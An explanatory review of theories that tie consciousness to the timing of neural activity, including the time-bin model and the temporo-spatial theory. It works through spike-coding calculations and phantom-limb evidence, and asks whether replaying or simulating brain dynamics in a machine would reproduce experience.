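# Consciousness as a temporal pattern of brain activity, and whether a machine could reproduce it

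## Conscious states, neural timing and what it means to reproduce a pattern

Consciousness is subjective experience, such as the feeling of a pain or the look of a colour. Neuroscientists have spent decades looking for the brain activity that accompanies it, and much of the search concerns which regions and circuits are involved. Some theorists emphasise timing instead. They hold that a person is conscious when neural events follow one another in a particular order, at particular intervals and for particular durations. In the boldest version of this view, it hardly matters where in the brain the events happen. This makes the old question of whether a machine could be conscious more pressing, since an order of events in time seems like something a machine could copy.

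Whether a machine could reproduce consciousness involves two questions. The first is whether it could go through the same dynamics as a brain, which is a matter of measurement, biology and computing power. The second is whether going through those dynamics would produce experience, which we can't answer by adding computing power.

### State, content and wakefulness

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, follow the philosopher Thomas Nagel in calling a system conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that system. A conscious state, then, is a period during which there is something it is like to be the subject, and its content is what the subject experiences in that period. The content can change while the conscious state continues, as when someone stops hearing a tune and starts noticing a toothache.

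Being awake is also different from being conscious, as dreaming shows most clearly. A dreamer can feel terror while lying with closed eyes and ignoring the room. *Dreaming, waking conscious experience, and the resting brain* (2013) describes the shift from waking to dreaming as more vivid imagery with weaker awareness of the outside world, and finds little evidence that a fundamentally different mechanism generates the experience. *Bridging dream and wake states* (2026) reports that people describe self-awareness, strong emotion and focused attention in both states.

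Wakefulness without consciousness seems to occur too. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and go through irregular cycles of sleep and waking but have no meaningful contact with their surroundings, and *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* (2019) compares some epileptic seizures to brief episodes of the same kind. The evidence here is weaker than it is for consciousness during dreams, because dreamers can describe their dreams after waking. According to the same review, some form of minimal consciousness may persist during some of the seizures.

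Clinicians often speak of "levels" of consciousness, which they judge by signs such as eye opening or a response to a command. "State" is a better term here because "level" is ambiguous and implies a ranking. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness* (2017) points out that some authors use "level" as a synonym for wakefulness, and *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over whether brain-damaged patients can be ranked on a single scale.

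The distinction affects what an experiment can show. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes a typical study, in which researchers flash a stimulus so faint or brief that people see it on some trials and miss it on others, and then compare the brain activity. Participants are conscious on both kinds of trial, so the comparison picks out activity that goes with one content, the flash. A theory of what switches on a conscious state needs a different contrast, such as dreaming versus dreamless sleep.

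### Spikes and their timing

Neurons signal to one another mostly with spikes (action potentials), which are electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A given neuron's spikes look much alike, so activity varies in which neurons fire and when. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, sends up to around ten spikes a second to thousands of others, with sub-millisecond precision, according to Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*.

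A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes in a window of time divided by the window's length. It is the easiest property of a neuron to measure, but it leaves out when the spikes occur within the window. Here is an invented record of three neurons over 400 milliseconds.

| Neuron | Spike times (ms) | Intervals between spikes (ms) | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 150, 250, 350 | 100, 100, 100 | 10 per second |
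| B | 50, 60, 340, 350 | 10, 280, 10 | 10 per second |
| C | 75, 175, 275, 375 | 100, 100, 100 | 10 per second |

All three have the same firing rate, but A and B have different temporal patterns. A fires at a steady beat, while B fires two quick pairs with a long silence between them. Dividing the 400 milliseconds into forty 10-millisecond slots, with at most one spike in each, gives 91,390 possible arrangements of four spikes, all with the same firing rate.

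A and C share a rhythm, a pattern that repeats at a regular interval, here every 100 milliseconds. Phase is position within the cycle. C always fires 25 milliseconds after A, which puts it a quarter of a cycle behind. Neuroscientists use "synchrony" both for neurons that fire at the same moments and for neurons that, like A and C, keep a fixed phase on a shared rhythm. B fires at the same time as A twice, at 50 and 350 milliseconds, but has no fixed place in A's cycle. When the activity of very many neurons rises and falls together, electrodes on the scalp can detect the rhythm.

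Another neuron could easily distinguish A from B. Suppose it simply adds up what it receives through a synapse (the junction between two neurons) whose effect fades with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) uses that value for a small model network. When the second spike of a pair in B arrives, 37 per cent of the first spike's effect remains, so the total reaches 1.37 times the effect of a single spike. A's spikes come 100 milliseconds apart, so almost nothing remains of one spike's effect when the next arrives, and the total never gets much above 1. A receiving neuron with a threshold of 1.2 would therefore fire twice for B and not at all for A.

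Whether brains use such differences is an empirical question. *Identifying Temporal Codes in Spontaneously Active Sensory Neurons* (2011) describes the usual test, which is whether the timing of spikes within a time window carries information beyond their number. Sometimes it does. *Spatiotemporal Spike Coding of Behavioral Adaptation in the Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2015) reports neurons in a frontal region whose spike counts barely changed between phases of a task but whose spike timing still distinguished the phases.

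Cariani and Baker (2025), in *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information*, draw a further distinction that is important for theories of consciousness. In what they call a channel code, the message depends on which neuron fires, so scrambling the neurons' labels scrambles the message. A temporal pattern code needs no labels, because a pattern means the same thing whichever neuron carries it. Many codes in their survey mix the two. The claim that only timing matters, wherever it occurs, is therefore much stronger than the fairly modest claim that timing matters.

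In Cariani and Baker's most striking example, certain black-and-white flicker patterns make people see colours that are not in the light, and electrical pulses with the same temporal pattern produce flashes of the same colours. This is good evidence that timing can determine the content of an experience. But we can infer little from it about conscious states, because the people were already conscious and the pulses still had to reach the visual system. Cariani and Baker call neural coding arguably the most fundamental unsolved problem in neuroscience. *Bracket Coding* (2026) also treats it as an open question which aspects of spiking affect downstream neurons, and over what timescales.

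### Four things "reproducing the dynamics" could mean

In the conceptually least demanding sense, reproducing a pattern means replaying it. Gidon and colleagues imagined recording every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button, then reproducing those spikes in the same neurons with a voltage clamp, a device that holds a neuron's voltage at a prescribed value. In the original run, neuron *a* fires and makes neuron *b* fire. In the replay, the clamp makes both fire at the recorded times, so *b*'s firing no longer depends on its connection to *a*. Physiologists have replayed a spike at a single squid synapse, and it evoked a response almost indistinguishable from the natural one.

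In 2025 Gidon and colleagues ran a computer version with five model neurons and two inputs. Green light switched on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switched on at most one input and made a single neuron fire. The team recorded the green run and played it back while showing the network red light. All five neurons fired exactly as they had for green, but the network could no longer respond differently to different inputs.

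Nobody has such a recording of a real brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no method yet captures single spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Calcium imaging has the widest coverage, tracking neurons by fluorescence at roughly 1 to 30 frames a second. Even at 30 frames a second, neuron B's paired spikes would usually land in one frame and look like a single event.

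In a statistical simulation, by contrast, a model computes its own activity from its parts and connections, and that activity only has to be of the right general kind. Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex, with about 4 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, and checked the result by comparing its spike statistics with those of an earlier version of the software. They ran the model with ten random seeds. No single spike in such a run is right or wrong, because there is no particular monkey's spike for it to match.

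The largest example so far, described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), is of this sort. The team simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the count of a human brain, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They took the large-scale wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which shows blocks of tissue but not synapses, and used software to fill in the connections between individual neurons. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann reports the physicist Thomas Nowotny's remark about a similar German project that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but not simulations *of the brain*.

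An exact simulation would compute one particular person's trajectory, spike by spike. The modeller would need that person's actual connections, the strength of each synapse, the condition of every neuron at the start, and all later sensory input. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers record activity from living brains but map synapses in dead, sliced ones, and that data sets aligning the two for the same individual are exceptionally rare. On the original run, an exact simulation and a replay would show identical spikes. If someone changed the light to red, only the simulation would do what the person would have done. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, insist on distinguishing a match to one recorded run from a match across inputs.

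All of this could happen at any speed. The macaque model ran about fifteen times slower than real time, so the toy record above would have taken it six seconds, with neuron A's spikes a second and a half apart. The simulation preserves the order of the steps but not their physical timing. In the system that Feng and colleagues built, signals need not even travel in the order that the model assigns to them. To save time, the system sends some spikes across the machine's network before their turn and holds them until the simulation reaches the proper step.

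The last sense therefore requires hardware that goes through the pattern in physical time, with real electrical events at the real intervals. This requirement concerns pace and physical make-up, and an engineer could combine it with a replay, a statistical model or an exact one. Whether it is reasonable depends on the theory. Ordinary accounts of computation describe it in steps, regardless of how long they take. Campero and colleagues note that this leaves a puzzle about what a subject would feel if someone paused the computation for a thousand years halfway through an experience.

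### Why a perfect copy would leave experience open

People normally learn about one another's experience from what others say and do, but copying the dynamics makes that evidence unreliable. In the replay, the woman presses the button because the controller drives her motor neurons, so her finger would move whether or not she saw anything green. An exact simulation of her, connected to a speech synthesizer, would say that it sees green because she would have said so, and her speech is part of what the engineers set out to copy.

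Looking at the neurons doesn't help either. Suppose the replayed brain does see green. Its synapses are idle during the replay, so blocking them all with a drug or a flash of light changes no spikes, and it is hard to see why the green should vanish. Cutting out the visual cortex and replaying its spikes in a dish changes no spikes either. Gidon and colleagues continue this reasoning until the neurons are scattered far apart and still, supposedly, share an experience. Anyone who finds that absurd can say that the replayed brain never saw green, but then two brains with identical firing differ in experience, and something besides the firing must matter. The thought experiment gives no reason to prefer either answer, but it shows that pointing to identical spikes cannot settle whether the experience is the same.

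The macaque simulation ran in a regime that resembles the resting activity of lightly anaesthetised monkeys, so even a perfect statistical match would be to brains whose conscious state is uncertain.

A familiar objection to exact simulation is that simulated water is not wet. Kanai and Ma reasonably answer that calling something a simulation proves nothing by itself, and that a sceptic has to name the structure the simulation lacks. But they also accept that digital simulation may fail if consciousness rests on chemistry or on electromagnetic fields. Real-time hardware could fail for the same reason if it lacked the right chemistry or fields. Campero and colleagues sort fourteen such objections and say they disagree among themselves about how strong the objections are. Zanichelli and colleagues survey the engineering and do not discuss consciousness.

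There are four competing positions on what a copy would need. According to the first, a purely temporal code switches on the conscious state, wherever in the brain it arises. According to the second, consciousness depends on dynamics that span many timescales and on how brain regions with different timescales work together. Computational functionalists hold that performing the right computation is enough, at any speed and in any material. Their opponents hold that physical time and the physical causes at work in a system matter in their own right.

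## The view that consciousness is switched on by a purely temporal code

The boldest claim about timing is that a particular sequence of signals switches on a conscious state, and that any suitable set of neurons, anywhere in the brain, can deliver it. Birgitta Dresp-Langley, of the French National Centre for Scientific Research, and J. Durup built a model on this claim in 2009. They call the sequence a temporal signature and compare it to a bar code that opens the electronic lock of a safe, keeps it open and closes it again. Their "time-bin model" is named after the short intervals, or bins, that make up a signature. Each bin either contains a signal or doesn't.

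The time-bin model describes the conscious state and leaves its content to other processes. When a person is tired, for example, brain signals register the tiredness, and in the model a separate mechanism makes the feeling conscious. Dreams give some reason to separate state from content. This separation distinguishes the model from its closest relatives, the working-memory models of Lisman, Idiart and Jensen. As Dresp-Langley explains in *Artificial Consciousness* (2023), those models hold about seven items, each represented by its own group of neurons, which fires in its own slot of a repeating cycle. The slot determines an item's place in the order, but the item's identity depends on which neurons fire, a dependence the time-bin model drops.

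### How signals become a signature

Most of the brain's work goes on without consciousness, in many places at once, and much of it depends on location. For example, touch on the hand and touch on the face go with activity in different parts of the cortex. In the model, some of this activity enters loops of long-range connections, either within the cortex or between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Signals travel round a loop repeatedly, or reverberate, so the activity can outlast whatever set it off. This part of the model is fairly conventional. Physiologists have found reverberation in both kinds of pathway, and Dehaene and colleagues had already argued that conscious report depends on loops between distant regions.

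In the model's loops, the timing of a message has to be separated from the information about where it originated, since a purely temporal signature can't depend on place. Dresp-Langley and Durup suggest that the brain does this by decorrelation, which in signal processing means reducing the cross-talk between channels. This doesn't seem to be enough, because reducing cross-talk keeps channels distinct, whereas a purely temporal code requires a message to stay the same when it changes channel. The model does not explain how decorrelation would achieve this.

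Special cells called principal resonant neurons then produce the signature. They sit at the corners of a closed polygon, and each edge is a path that delays a signal by a whole number of bins. In an invented triangle of neurons A, B and C, the delays could be 2 bins from A to B, 3 from B to C and 5 from C back to A. The model's bins last about 6 milliseconds, so if A fires at time zero, B fires at about 12 milliseconds, C at 30 and A again at 60. Written as ones and zeros, with one digit per bin, one lap of the triangle is 1010010000.

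If a fresh input reaches A just as the signal from C returns, A stays active and the connections along the loop grow stronger. This is Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. Signals on paths too slow to meet the next input die out. Many loops do this in parallel, and when enough activity coincides in one of them, its signature crosses a statistical threshold and the conscious state begins. Only that loop produces the conscious state, which would explain why people have one stream of consciousness at a time. Below the threshold, the same memories and perceptions can circulate without the person experiencing them. Nobody has put a value on the threshold, which Dresp-Langley still described as unknown in 2023.

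The triangle also shows two gaps in the model. First, the model leaves unclear whether a signature is the firing of one neuron or of the whole loop. This matters because an electrode in A would pick up one spike every 60 milliseconds and miss the others. Second, resonance favours repetition, which limits the number of possible signatures. A conscious state in the model lasts about 300 milliseconds, and in that time the triangle goes through the same ten digits five times. There are only 1,024 ten-digit sequences of ones and zeros. To use all fifty bins freely, a loop would have to take the full 300 milliseconds to come round, or loops of different lengths would have to combine.

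### Learned and innate signatures

The idea that certain firing patterns produce experience is older than the time-bin model. In *On the Possibility of Universal Neural Coding of Subjective Experience* (1999), Helekar started from the observation that much neural activity occurs without experience. He proposed that some temporal or spatiotemporal patterns have a link to subjective experience that is essentially innate and the same in everyone, while others lack this link and produce no experience however often they recur.

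Dresp-Langley and Durup replace the innate link with a learned one. In their account, a newborn's brain produces patterns spontaneously, and the connection between a pattern and any particular experience is nearly arbitrary. Patterns that recur become stable, others fade, and fewer remain as the brain learns to handle more complex coincidences, a process they call developmental selection. They also make the startling claim that phenomenal consciousness begins at around two or three years of age, but they offer no measurement to support it.

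Dresp-Langley objects that a genetic link conflicts with the evidence that experience reshapes the brain. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Helekar also gives development and changing synapses a role in building the circuits that generate the patterns. He treats the link between a pattern and what it feels like as fixed, and a brain could rewire itself heavily without altering that link. Developmental selection explains how a pattern becomes frequent and stable, but it doesn't explain why the pattern is experienced. The rhythm that drives breathing, for example, repeats throughout life, mostly unnoticed. Helekar's question of why some patterns feel like something and others don't applies to learned signatures as much as to innate ones.

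The model's learning mechanism draws on Adaptive Resonance Theory, which Grossberg developed to explain how a brain can keep learning without losing what it already knows. In that theory, the brain compares incoming activity with expectations from long-term memory. A match produces a coincidence signal, and repeated matches lead to a resonant state. Grossberg holds that all conscious states are resonant states, which attention or volition helps to bring about.

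The time-bin model keeps Grossberg's matching and resonance but drops their dependence on location in the brain. Grossberg's resonances occur in particular pathways, including the "What" and "Where" streams, which process the identity and position of objects. Dresp-Langley and Durup consider this too close to perception to explain the conscious state itself, so they add a higher level of resonance that depends on timing alone. Grossberg's simulations give this proposal limited support, because they show that matching can work in networks where location carries meaning but do not establish that it would still work without that information.

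### Fifty bits and a lifetime of moments

The length of a bin depends on how precisely neurons can time their signals. Dresp-Langley and Durup add up the variability in synaptic delays and the refractory period, the brief pause after a spike when a neuron cannot fire again. They choose 6 milliseconds from estimates that range from 3 to 10. A 300-millisecond state therefore contains 50 bins. Each bin has two options, so there are 2^50 possible patterns, or about 1.13 quadrillion.

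Someone who lives for 80 years and is awake for 16 hours a day has about 1.68 billion waking seconds, or 5.6 billion moments of 300 milliseconds. There are some 200,000 possible patterns for each of those moments, so every moment could have its own. Even 33 places would be enough, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. The result is quite sensitive to the assumptions, however, and Helekar worked with states of 30 milliseconds and bins of 3 milliseconds.

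| Length of state | Length of bin | Places | Possible patterns | Moments in the 80-year waking life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 3 ms | 10 | 1,024 | 56 billion |
| 300 ms | 10 ms | 30 | 1.07 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 300 ms | 6 ms | 50 | 1.13 quadrillion | 5.6 billion |
| 300 ms | 3 ms | 100 | 1.27 × 10^30 | 5.6 billion |

Fifty bits is very little information for a conscious scene. Dresp-Langley cites an estimate that the optic nerve carries about 100 million bits a second, or 30 million bits in 300 milliseconds. But a signature could pick out a stored representation many times larger than itself, as a bar code does. A bar code only has to differ from the others in the shop, and the till looks up the product. The brain would still need a way to look up the representation and somewhere to store it. Even if the signature is purely temporal, the lookup mechanism and the stored memories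 may depend heavily on where neurons are and how they connect.

A single neuron in a fly has almost as varied a repertoire as the model gives to a human conscious state. Strong, Koberle and colleagues, in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, recorded from a motion-sensitive neuron in a fly's visual system while the fly watched moving stripes. They divided the spikes into 3-millisecond bins and measured how varied the resulting sequences were. The variety came to 157 bits a second, of which 78 bits carried information about the motion and the rest was noise. Over 300 milliseconds, that is about 47 bits of variety and 23 bits of information. The size of the repertoire therefore cannot be what distinguishes conscious activity from other neural activity.

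At its usual firing rate, a single human neuron would also produce only a small fraction of the possible signatures. A sequence with signals in half its bins has 25 signals in 300 milliseconds, or 83 a second. Cortical neurons can fire that fast for short periods, but they more typically average around ten spikes a second, which gives three in 300 milliseconds. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) treats the general case, in which the number of spikes is fixed and only their positions vary. Three spikes in fifty bins can be arranged in 19,600 ways, or about 14 bits, which is about a tenth of the 192,000 moments in a single waking day.

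A group of neurons could fill the bins more easily. A dozen cells firing independently at ten spikes a second would put at least one spike in about half of them. With fifty such cells, though, 95 per cent of the bins would contain a spike, and almost every sequence would be a row of ones. In the model's very large networks, a "signal" would have to be rarer than a spike, such as many cells firing together.

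Noise further reduces the number of available signatures. Strong's team showed the fly the same motion repeatedly and recorded slightly different spikes each time. Dresp-Langley and Durup accept that a signature needn't be perfectly accurate, only robust, but tolerating errors leaves fewer distinct signatures. Suppose the lock accepts a sequence with up to four wrong bins out of fifty. Each signature then occupies 251,176 sequences, so at most about 4.5 billion signatures can exist without overlapping, slightly fewer than the moments in the 80-year life. This doesn't necessarily refute the model, because people may return to the same conscious state many times. But no real brain would approach the theoretical maximum of 1.13 quadrillion signatures.

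### The figure of 61 bits

When Dresp-Langley returned to the calculation in 2023, she gave two results. The state contains 50 bits if a deterministic signal occurs in each bin, and 61 bits if signal and silence are equally probable. Neither description fits its number. If *p* is the probability of a signal, the information in one bin is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

When a signal is certain, *p* is 1 and the bin carries no information, because the outcome is already known. When signal and silence are equally likely, *p* is one half and the bin carries 1 bit, the maximum. Fifty such bins therefore carry 50 bits if they are independent, and fewer if they aren't. Carrying 61 bits would require either 61 bins, each just under 5 milliseconds long, or more than two options per bin.

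She credits the approach to *Spikes*, a 1997 book by Rieke and colleagues, and states no further assumption. The likeliest explanation is a formula for spikes that arrive at random around a steady average rate. It appears in *Entropy and information in neural spike trains*, a separate paper that shares its main title with the fly study but has the subtitle *Progress on the sampling problem*. If *r* is the average rate, *T* the length of the recording and *τ* the length of a bin, the information in bits is

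$$S = \frac{rT}{\ln 2}\left[-\ln\left(1-e^{-r\tau}\right)+\frac{r\tau e^{-r\tau}}{1-e^{-r\tau}}\right].$$

If half of the fifty bins contain signals, the natural values are 25 for *rT* and 0.5 for *rτ*, and the formula gives 61.4 bits.

The formula multiplies the information in one interval between spikes by the expected number of spikes. This works when bins are so short that two spikes rarely share one, but here they often would. Twenty-five spikes arriving at random would occupy only about 20 of the 50 bins, and multiplying by 20 instead of 25 lowers the total to about 48 bits. The extra information comes from counting several spikes in the same bin, but the model allows only signal or silence in each bin, so the correct maximum is 50 bits. Dresp-Langley doesn't say that she used this formula, but it gives her number when applied to her values.

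### Phantom limbs and the map of the body

The model's main clinical argument comes from phantom limbs. People who have lost an arm often still feel it, sometimes painfully. According to experiments Dresp-Langley cites, a third of them feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand, and different spots on the face correspond to different fingers. Ramachandran and colleagues explained this by cortical remapping. The primary somatosensory cortex, the strip of the brain that first handles touch, contains a map of the body in which the hand lies near the face. They proposed that input from the face takes over the hand's area of the map once the hand is gone.

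Dresp-Langley and Durup reason that if the map changes so drastically and the person still feels the hand, something other than the map must preserve the sensation. They propose that the temporal signature persists.

This inference was doubtful even if remapping does occur. If a touch on the cheek feels like a touch on the thumb because it now activates the old thumb area, then the location of the activity determines what the person feels, which looks like evidence for a spatial code. Phantom sensations also concern what a person is conscious of rather than whether they are conscious, since an amputee who stopped feeling the phantom would still be conscious.

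The more serious problem is that the map may not change at all. Most earlier studies compared amputees with other people, so they could not show what an amputee's brain had looked like before the operation. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by scanning the same people before and after surgery. Over seven years they found 18 candidates. Six were scanned before surgery, and three completed the study. Those three each had two scans before surgery and more scans three and six months after it. One was scanned again after a year and a half, and another after five years. Sixteen people with both arms intact had four scans over the same six-month schedule.

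In the scanner, the participants tapped individual fingers, pursed their lips and flexed their toes. After the amputation, they did the same with their phantom fingers. These were real attempts at movement. They contracted muscles in the remaining part of the arm and activated the sensorimotor cortex in a way that imagining the movement did not.

The hand map did not move after the operation. For each finger, the team compared the pattern of activity before the operation with the pattern for the phantom finger six months after it, and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.91. They also trained software on the earlier scans to recognise which finger a person was moving, then tested it on scans of phantom finger movements. It was right 90 per cent of the time for the participant scanned after a year and a half, 67 per cent for the one scanned after five years and 89 per cent for the third at six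 months. All three were well above chance. The participant with the lowest score had limited control of the fingers even before losing the arm.

The lips did not take over the hand area either. Lip activity there stayed within the comparison group's range, and 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier had similar maps. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, had already found maps of individual missing fingers decades after amputation, though they had no scans from before it. Researchers studying monkeys could not ask them to move their phantom fingers. Schone and colleagues think that earlier researchers saw a takeover because they tested only the remaining body parts and assigned the hand area to whichever produced the strongest response.

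There were only three participants, and a few measures did shift. Finger patterns became somewhat less distinct in some comparisons, and in one participant the difference between lip and thumb activity grew at six months but was back to normal at five years. Other researchers have reported remapping in children. Still, the face did not take over the hand's area in any of the three participants, even though they had different diseases and different operations. This is much better evidence about what happens to an adult's map than the comparisons between people that the remapping hypothesis relied on.

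So the phantom-limb argument loses its premise. If the hand's area is still there and active, it can explain why the person still feels a hand, without a signature that survives the loss of its location. A person can still have a vivid sensation without input from the body part concerned. This fits the idea of activity that the brain sustains by itself, but it fits a spatial code equally well. The transfer of touch from face to phantom hand still needs an explanation, since Schone's team measured lip movements and didn't test for it.

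The study doesn't refute the time-bin model, though. The scanner took one image every 1.5 seconds, long enough for 250 of the model's bins, so it could not have detected a signature. Another clinical condition is more direct evidence against the idea that location is irrelevant. After damage to the parietal lobe on one side of the brain, some patients become unaware of things on the opposite side of space, although their brains still process some of what is there. Dresp-Langley concludes that the damage affects access to consciousness but spares the representations. But according to the model, if some of the neurons that deliver a signature die, others elsewhere can take over. The unawareness that persists in some patients suggests that neurons elsewhere cannot easily do so.

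### One signature, different experiences

In the time-bin model, each conscious state should have a unique temporal signature. Yet the same signature can accompany different experiences on different occasions, and different signatures can produce the sense that something has happened before. Dresp-Langley and Durup use these possibilities to explain déjà vu and false impressions of novelty. It is puzzling that the experience can vary if the signature fixes the conscious state.

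One way to avoid outright contradiction is to keep the distinction between state and content. The signature would determine that the person is in a certain conscious state, and the content would depend on which memories and sensations were available at the time. The same signature could therefore produce the same state with different content on different days.

But this makes it hard to say what the quadrillion patterns are for. A mechanism that only switched consciousness on could use the same pattern every time. Many different signatures are useful only if conscious states differ from one another, and the obvious way for them to differ is in content. If that is why there are so many, the signature carries information about content after all, and state and content are no longer clearly separate. The account of development also supports this conclusion, since on that account the link between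 signature and content becomes less arbitrary with learning, and in some cases deterministic.

Dresp-Langley and Durup could reply that links are loose early on and become fixed later. They would then need a way to tell loose links from fixed ones. Otherwise any result would fit the model, since they could call a link loose if the same signature occurred with different experiences and fixed if the experiences matched. Whether signatures fix content also affects what copying one could achieve. If they do, reproducing a signature in the brain that learned it might bring back a particular experience. If they don't, it would at most make the person conscious, and what they experienced would depend on the rest of the brain.

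### Other networks and the missing recordings

The model does not restrict signatures to human brains. It allows networks with very different structures, including those of other species, to produce equivalent, though not necessarily identical, conscious states. Its authors ask what this would imply for the brains of Martians and robots, and they call the quality of any such experience completely uncertain. Dresp-Langley has since argued that no artificial system is likely to match the lifelong learning behind human consciousness. That objection is about how hard signatures are to acquire, and the 2009 model does not tie them to a particular material.

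In Dresp-Langley and Durup's view, the temporal signature triggers consciousness only in a resonant circuit whose activity passes the threshold. They deny that a conscious state is identical with a physical pattern, so going through the right fifty-place sequence is not enough to make something conscious.

They need that restriction because signatures would otherwise occur too often by accident. On a rough calculation, if the 86 billion neurons of a human brain were divided into groups of twelve and every neuron fired at random ten times a second, any given signature would appear in one of the groups about once every sixteen minutes. If the brain had learned a million signatures, accidental matches would occur roughly a thousand times a second, even in dreamless sleep. So the sequence can't be enough by itself. Much of the explanation has to come from the circuit and the threshold, which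 are the least detailed parts of the model. If only certain circuits can respond to a signature, it is also less clear in what sense the code is *purely* temporal.

Each of these points lacks direct evidence. Nobody has recorded a temporal signature. Dresp-Langley and Durup acknowledged in 2009 that nobody had empirically described resonators that receive, amplify and pass on time-patterned messages in the brain. Dresp-Langley repeated the point in 2023, adding that stable "tags", which would let new information reach consciousness reliably over time, have never been found. The case for the model includes research on rhythms near 40 cycles a second, which become less coherent under anaesthesia, but a steady rhythm repeats every 25 milliseconds and does not resemble a bar code with fifty places.

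A proper test of this view would need recordings from many neurons at once, precise to a few milliseconds, as people pass in and out of consciousness. For the view to hold, the same sequences would have to appear in different groups of neurons while people were awake or dreaming, and stay below the threshold in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. Researchers would also have to produce a sequence in a different group of neurons and see whether the conscious state followed. If it followed only when particular regions were involved, the code would be at least partly spatial.

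## The view that consciousness depends on brain dynamics across many timescales

Georg Northoff, a psychiatrist and philosopher at the University of Ottawa, and the neuroscientist Zirui Huang published their temporo-spatial theory of consciousness in 2017. It holds that a conscious brain is active on many timescales at once, and that it matters which regions are fast and which are slow. The time-bin model, by contrast, relies on one short timescale and treats location as irrelevant. The temporo-spatial theory starts from spontaneous activity, which continues whether or not anything is happening to the person. *From Shorter to Longer Timescales* (Northoff and Zilio, 2022) calls the brain's response to a stimulus just the tip of the iceberg.

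### Four mechanisms

Northoff and Huang divide consciousness into four aspects and give each its own mechanism. Huang (2023), in *Temporospatial Nestedness in Consciousness*, treats one of these mechanisms, nestedness, as the foundation for the others. In a conscious brain, fast fluctuations sit inside slower ones, and the brain's regions form a matching hierarchy. Nestedness accounts for the conscious state, which *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape* describes as a readiness for stimuli to become consciously perceived.

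Alignment accounts for the content of consciousness. Someone who is played the same very faint sound repeatedly will notice it sometimes and miss it other times. According to Huang, this depends partly on where the brain's spontaneous rhythm is in its cycle when the sound arrives. Alignment also occurs over longer periods, as when a listener's brain follows the pace of a story. Huang extends the idea to a lifetime of adjustment between a brain and its surroundings.

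Expansion is supposed to explain why the content feels like anything. A picture of a face activates the primary visual cortex before the person sees anything. Experience begins once the activity has lasted long enough and spread far enough, though Huang gives no figure for either. He cites experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the response. In conscious people the response spreads and persists, while in unconscious people it may stay local, fade early or both. Northoff and Zilio add that the stimulus interacts with the existing activity rather than adding a fixed response to it, so its effect depends on what the brain was already doing.

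The fourth mechanism, globalisation, makes the content available for thought and report when activity reaches loops between the frontal and parietal lobes. Without it, someone could experience a thing but be unable to report it. Huang acknowledges that this mechanism resembles global workspace theory.

*What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (2024) traces the four aspects back to Northoff's earlier model, which had three aspects, level, content and form. Form meant the way a stimulus fits into the brain's resting activity. The present theory merges form with content.

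### How long a region stays like itself

An intrinsic neural timescale is the time over which a region's activity stays correlated with its own recent past. Researchers calculate it from the autocorrelation function, which compares a signal with a delayed copy of itself. For a recording of *T* readings *y*₁ to *y*_T with average *ȳ*, the autocorrelation at a delay, or lag, of *k* readings is

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)(y_{t-k}-\bar y)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)^2}.$$

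At a lag of zero the result is always 1, because the signal matches itself perfectly.

Here are two invented regions. A reading every 50 milliseconds shows whether activity is one unit above average (+) or one unit below (−).

- Sensory region: + + + − + − − − + + − −
- Association region: + + + + + + − − − − − −

Shifting the copy by one reading leaves 11 pairs to compare. In the association region, ten pairs match and one doesn't, which gives (10 − 1)/12, or 0.75. In the sensory region, six pairs match and five don't, which gives (6 − 5)/12, or about 0.08.

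| Lag | Sensory region | Association region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1 | 1 |
| 50 ms | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 100 ms | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| 150 ms | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 200 ms | 0.17 | 0 |

*Cross-species evidence for the refinement of intrinsic neural timescales* (2025) reduces the curve to a single number, the lag at which autocorrelation falls to half. This "autocorrelation window" is 100 milliseconds for the association region and less than 50 for the sensory one. Other studies use the lag at which the curve reaches zero, which is 200 milliseconds for the association region. *The brain and its time* (2021) lists several more definitions, including the area under the curve, which *Dendrites contribute to the gradient of intrinsic timescales* recommends for slow recordings such as brain scans. Two studies that both report "longer timescales" may therefore have measured slightly different things.

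Real brains show the same contrast between regions. Sensory areas tend to have short timescales, which would suit them to tracking rapid changes, while association areas tend to have long ones, which would suit them to combining events. In Huang's example, the brain of someone listening to a story processes words over hundreds of milliseconds, sentences over a few seconds and paragraphs over tens of seconds.

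Northoff and Zilio think that experience needs brain activity on three timescales. They propose that the brain binds inputs into one content over 100 to 300 milliseconds, relates contents to one another over up to about three seconds, and fits them into the stream of consciousness over longer periods. The last word of a sentence, for example, can change what a listener pictures for an earlier word. Someone who hears "The mouse in my office is broken" pictures a computer mouse, while someone who hears "The mouse in my office is dead" pictures an animal. Northoff and Zilio object that integrated information theory, a rival account, covers only the shortest of the three timescales.

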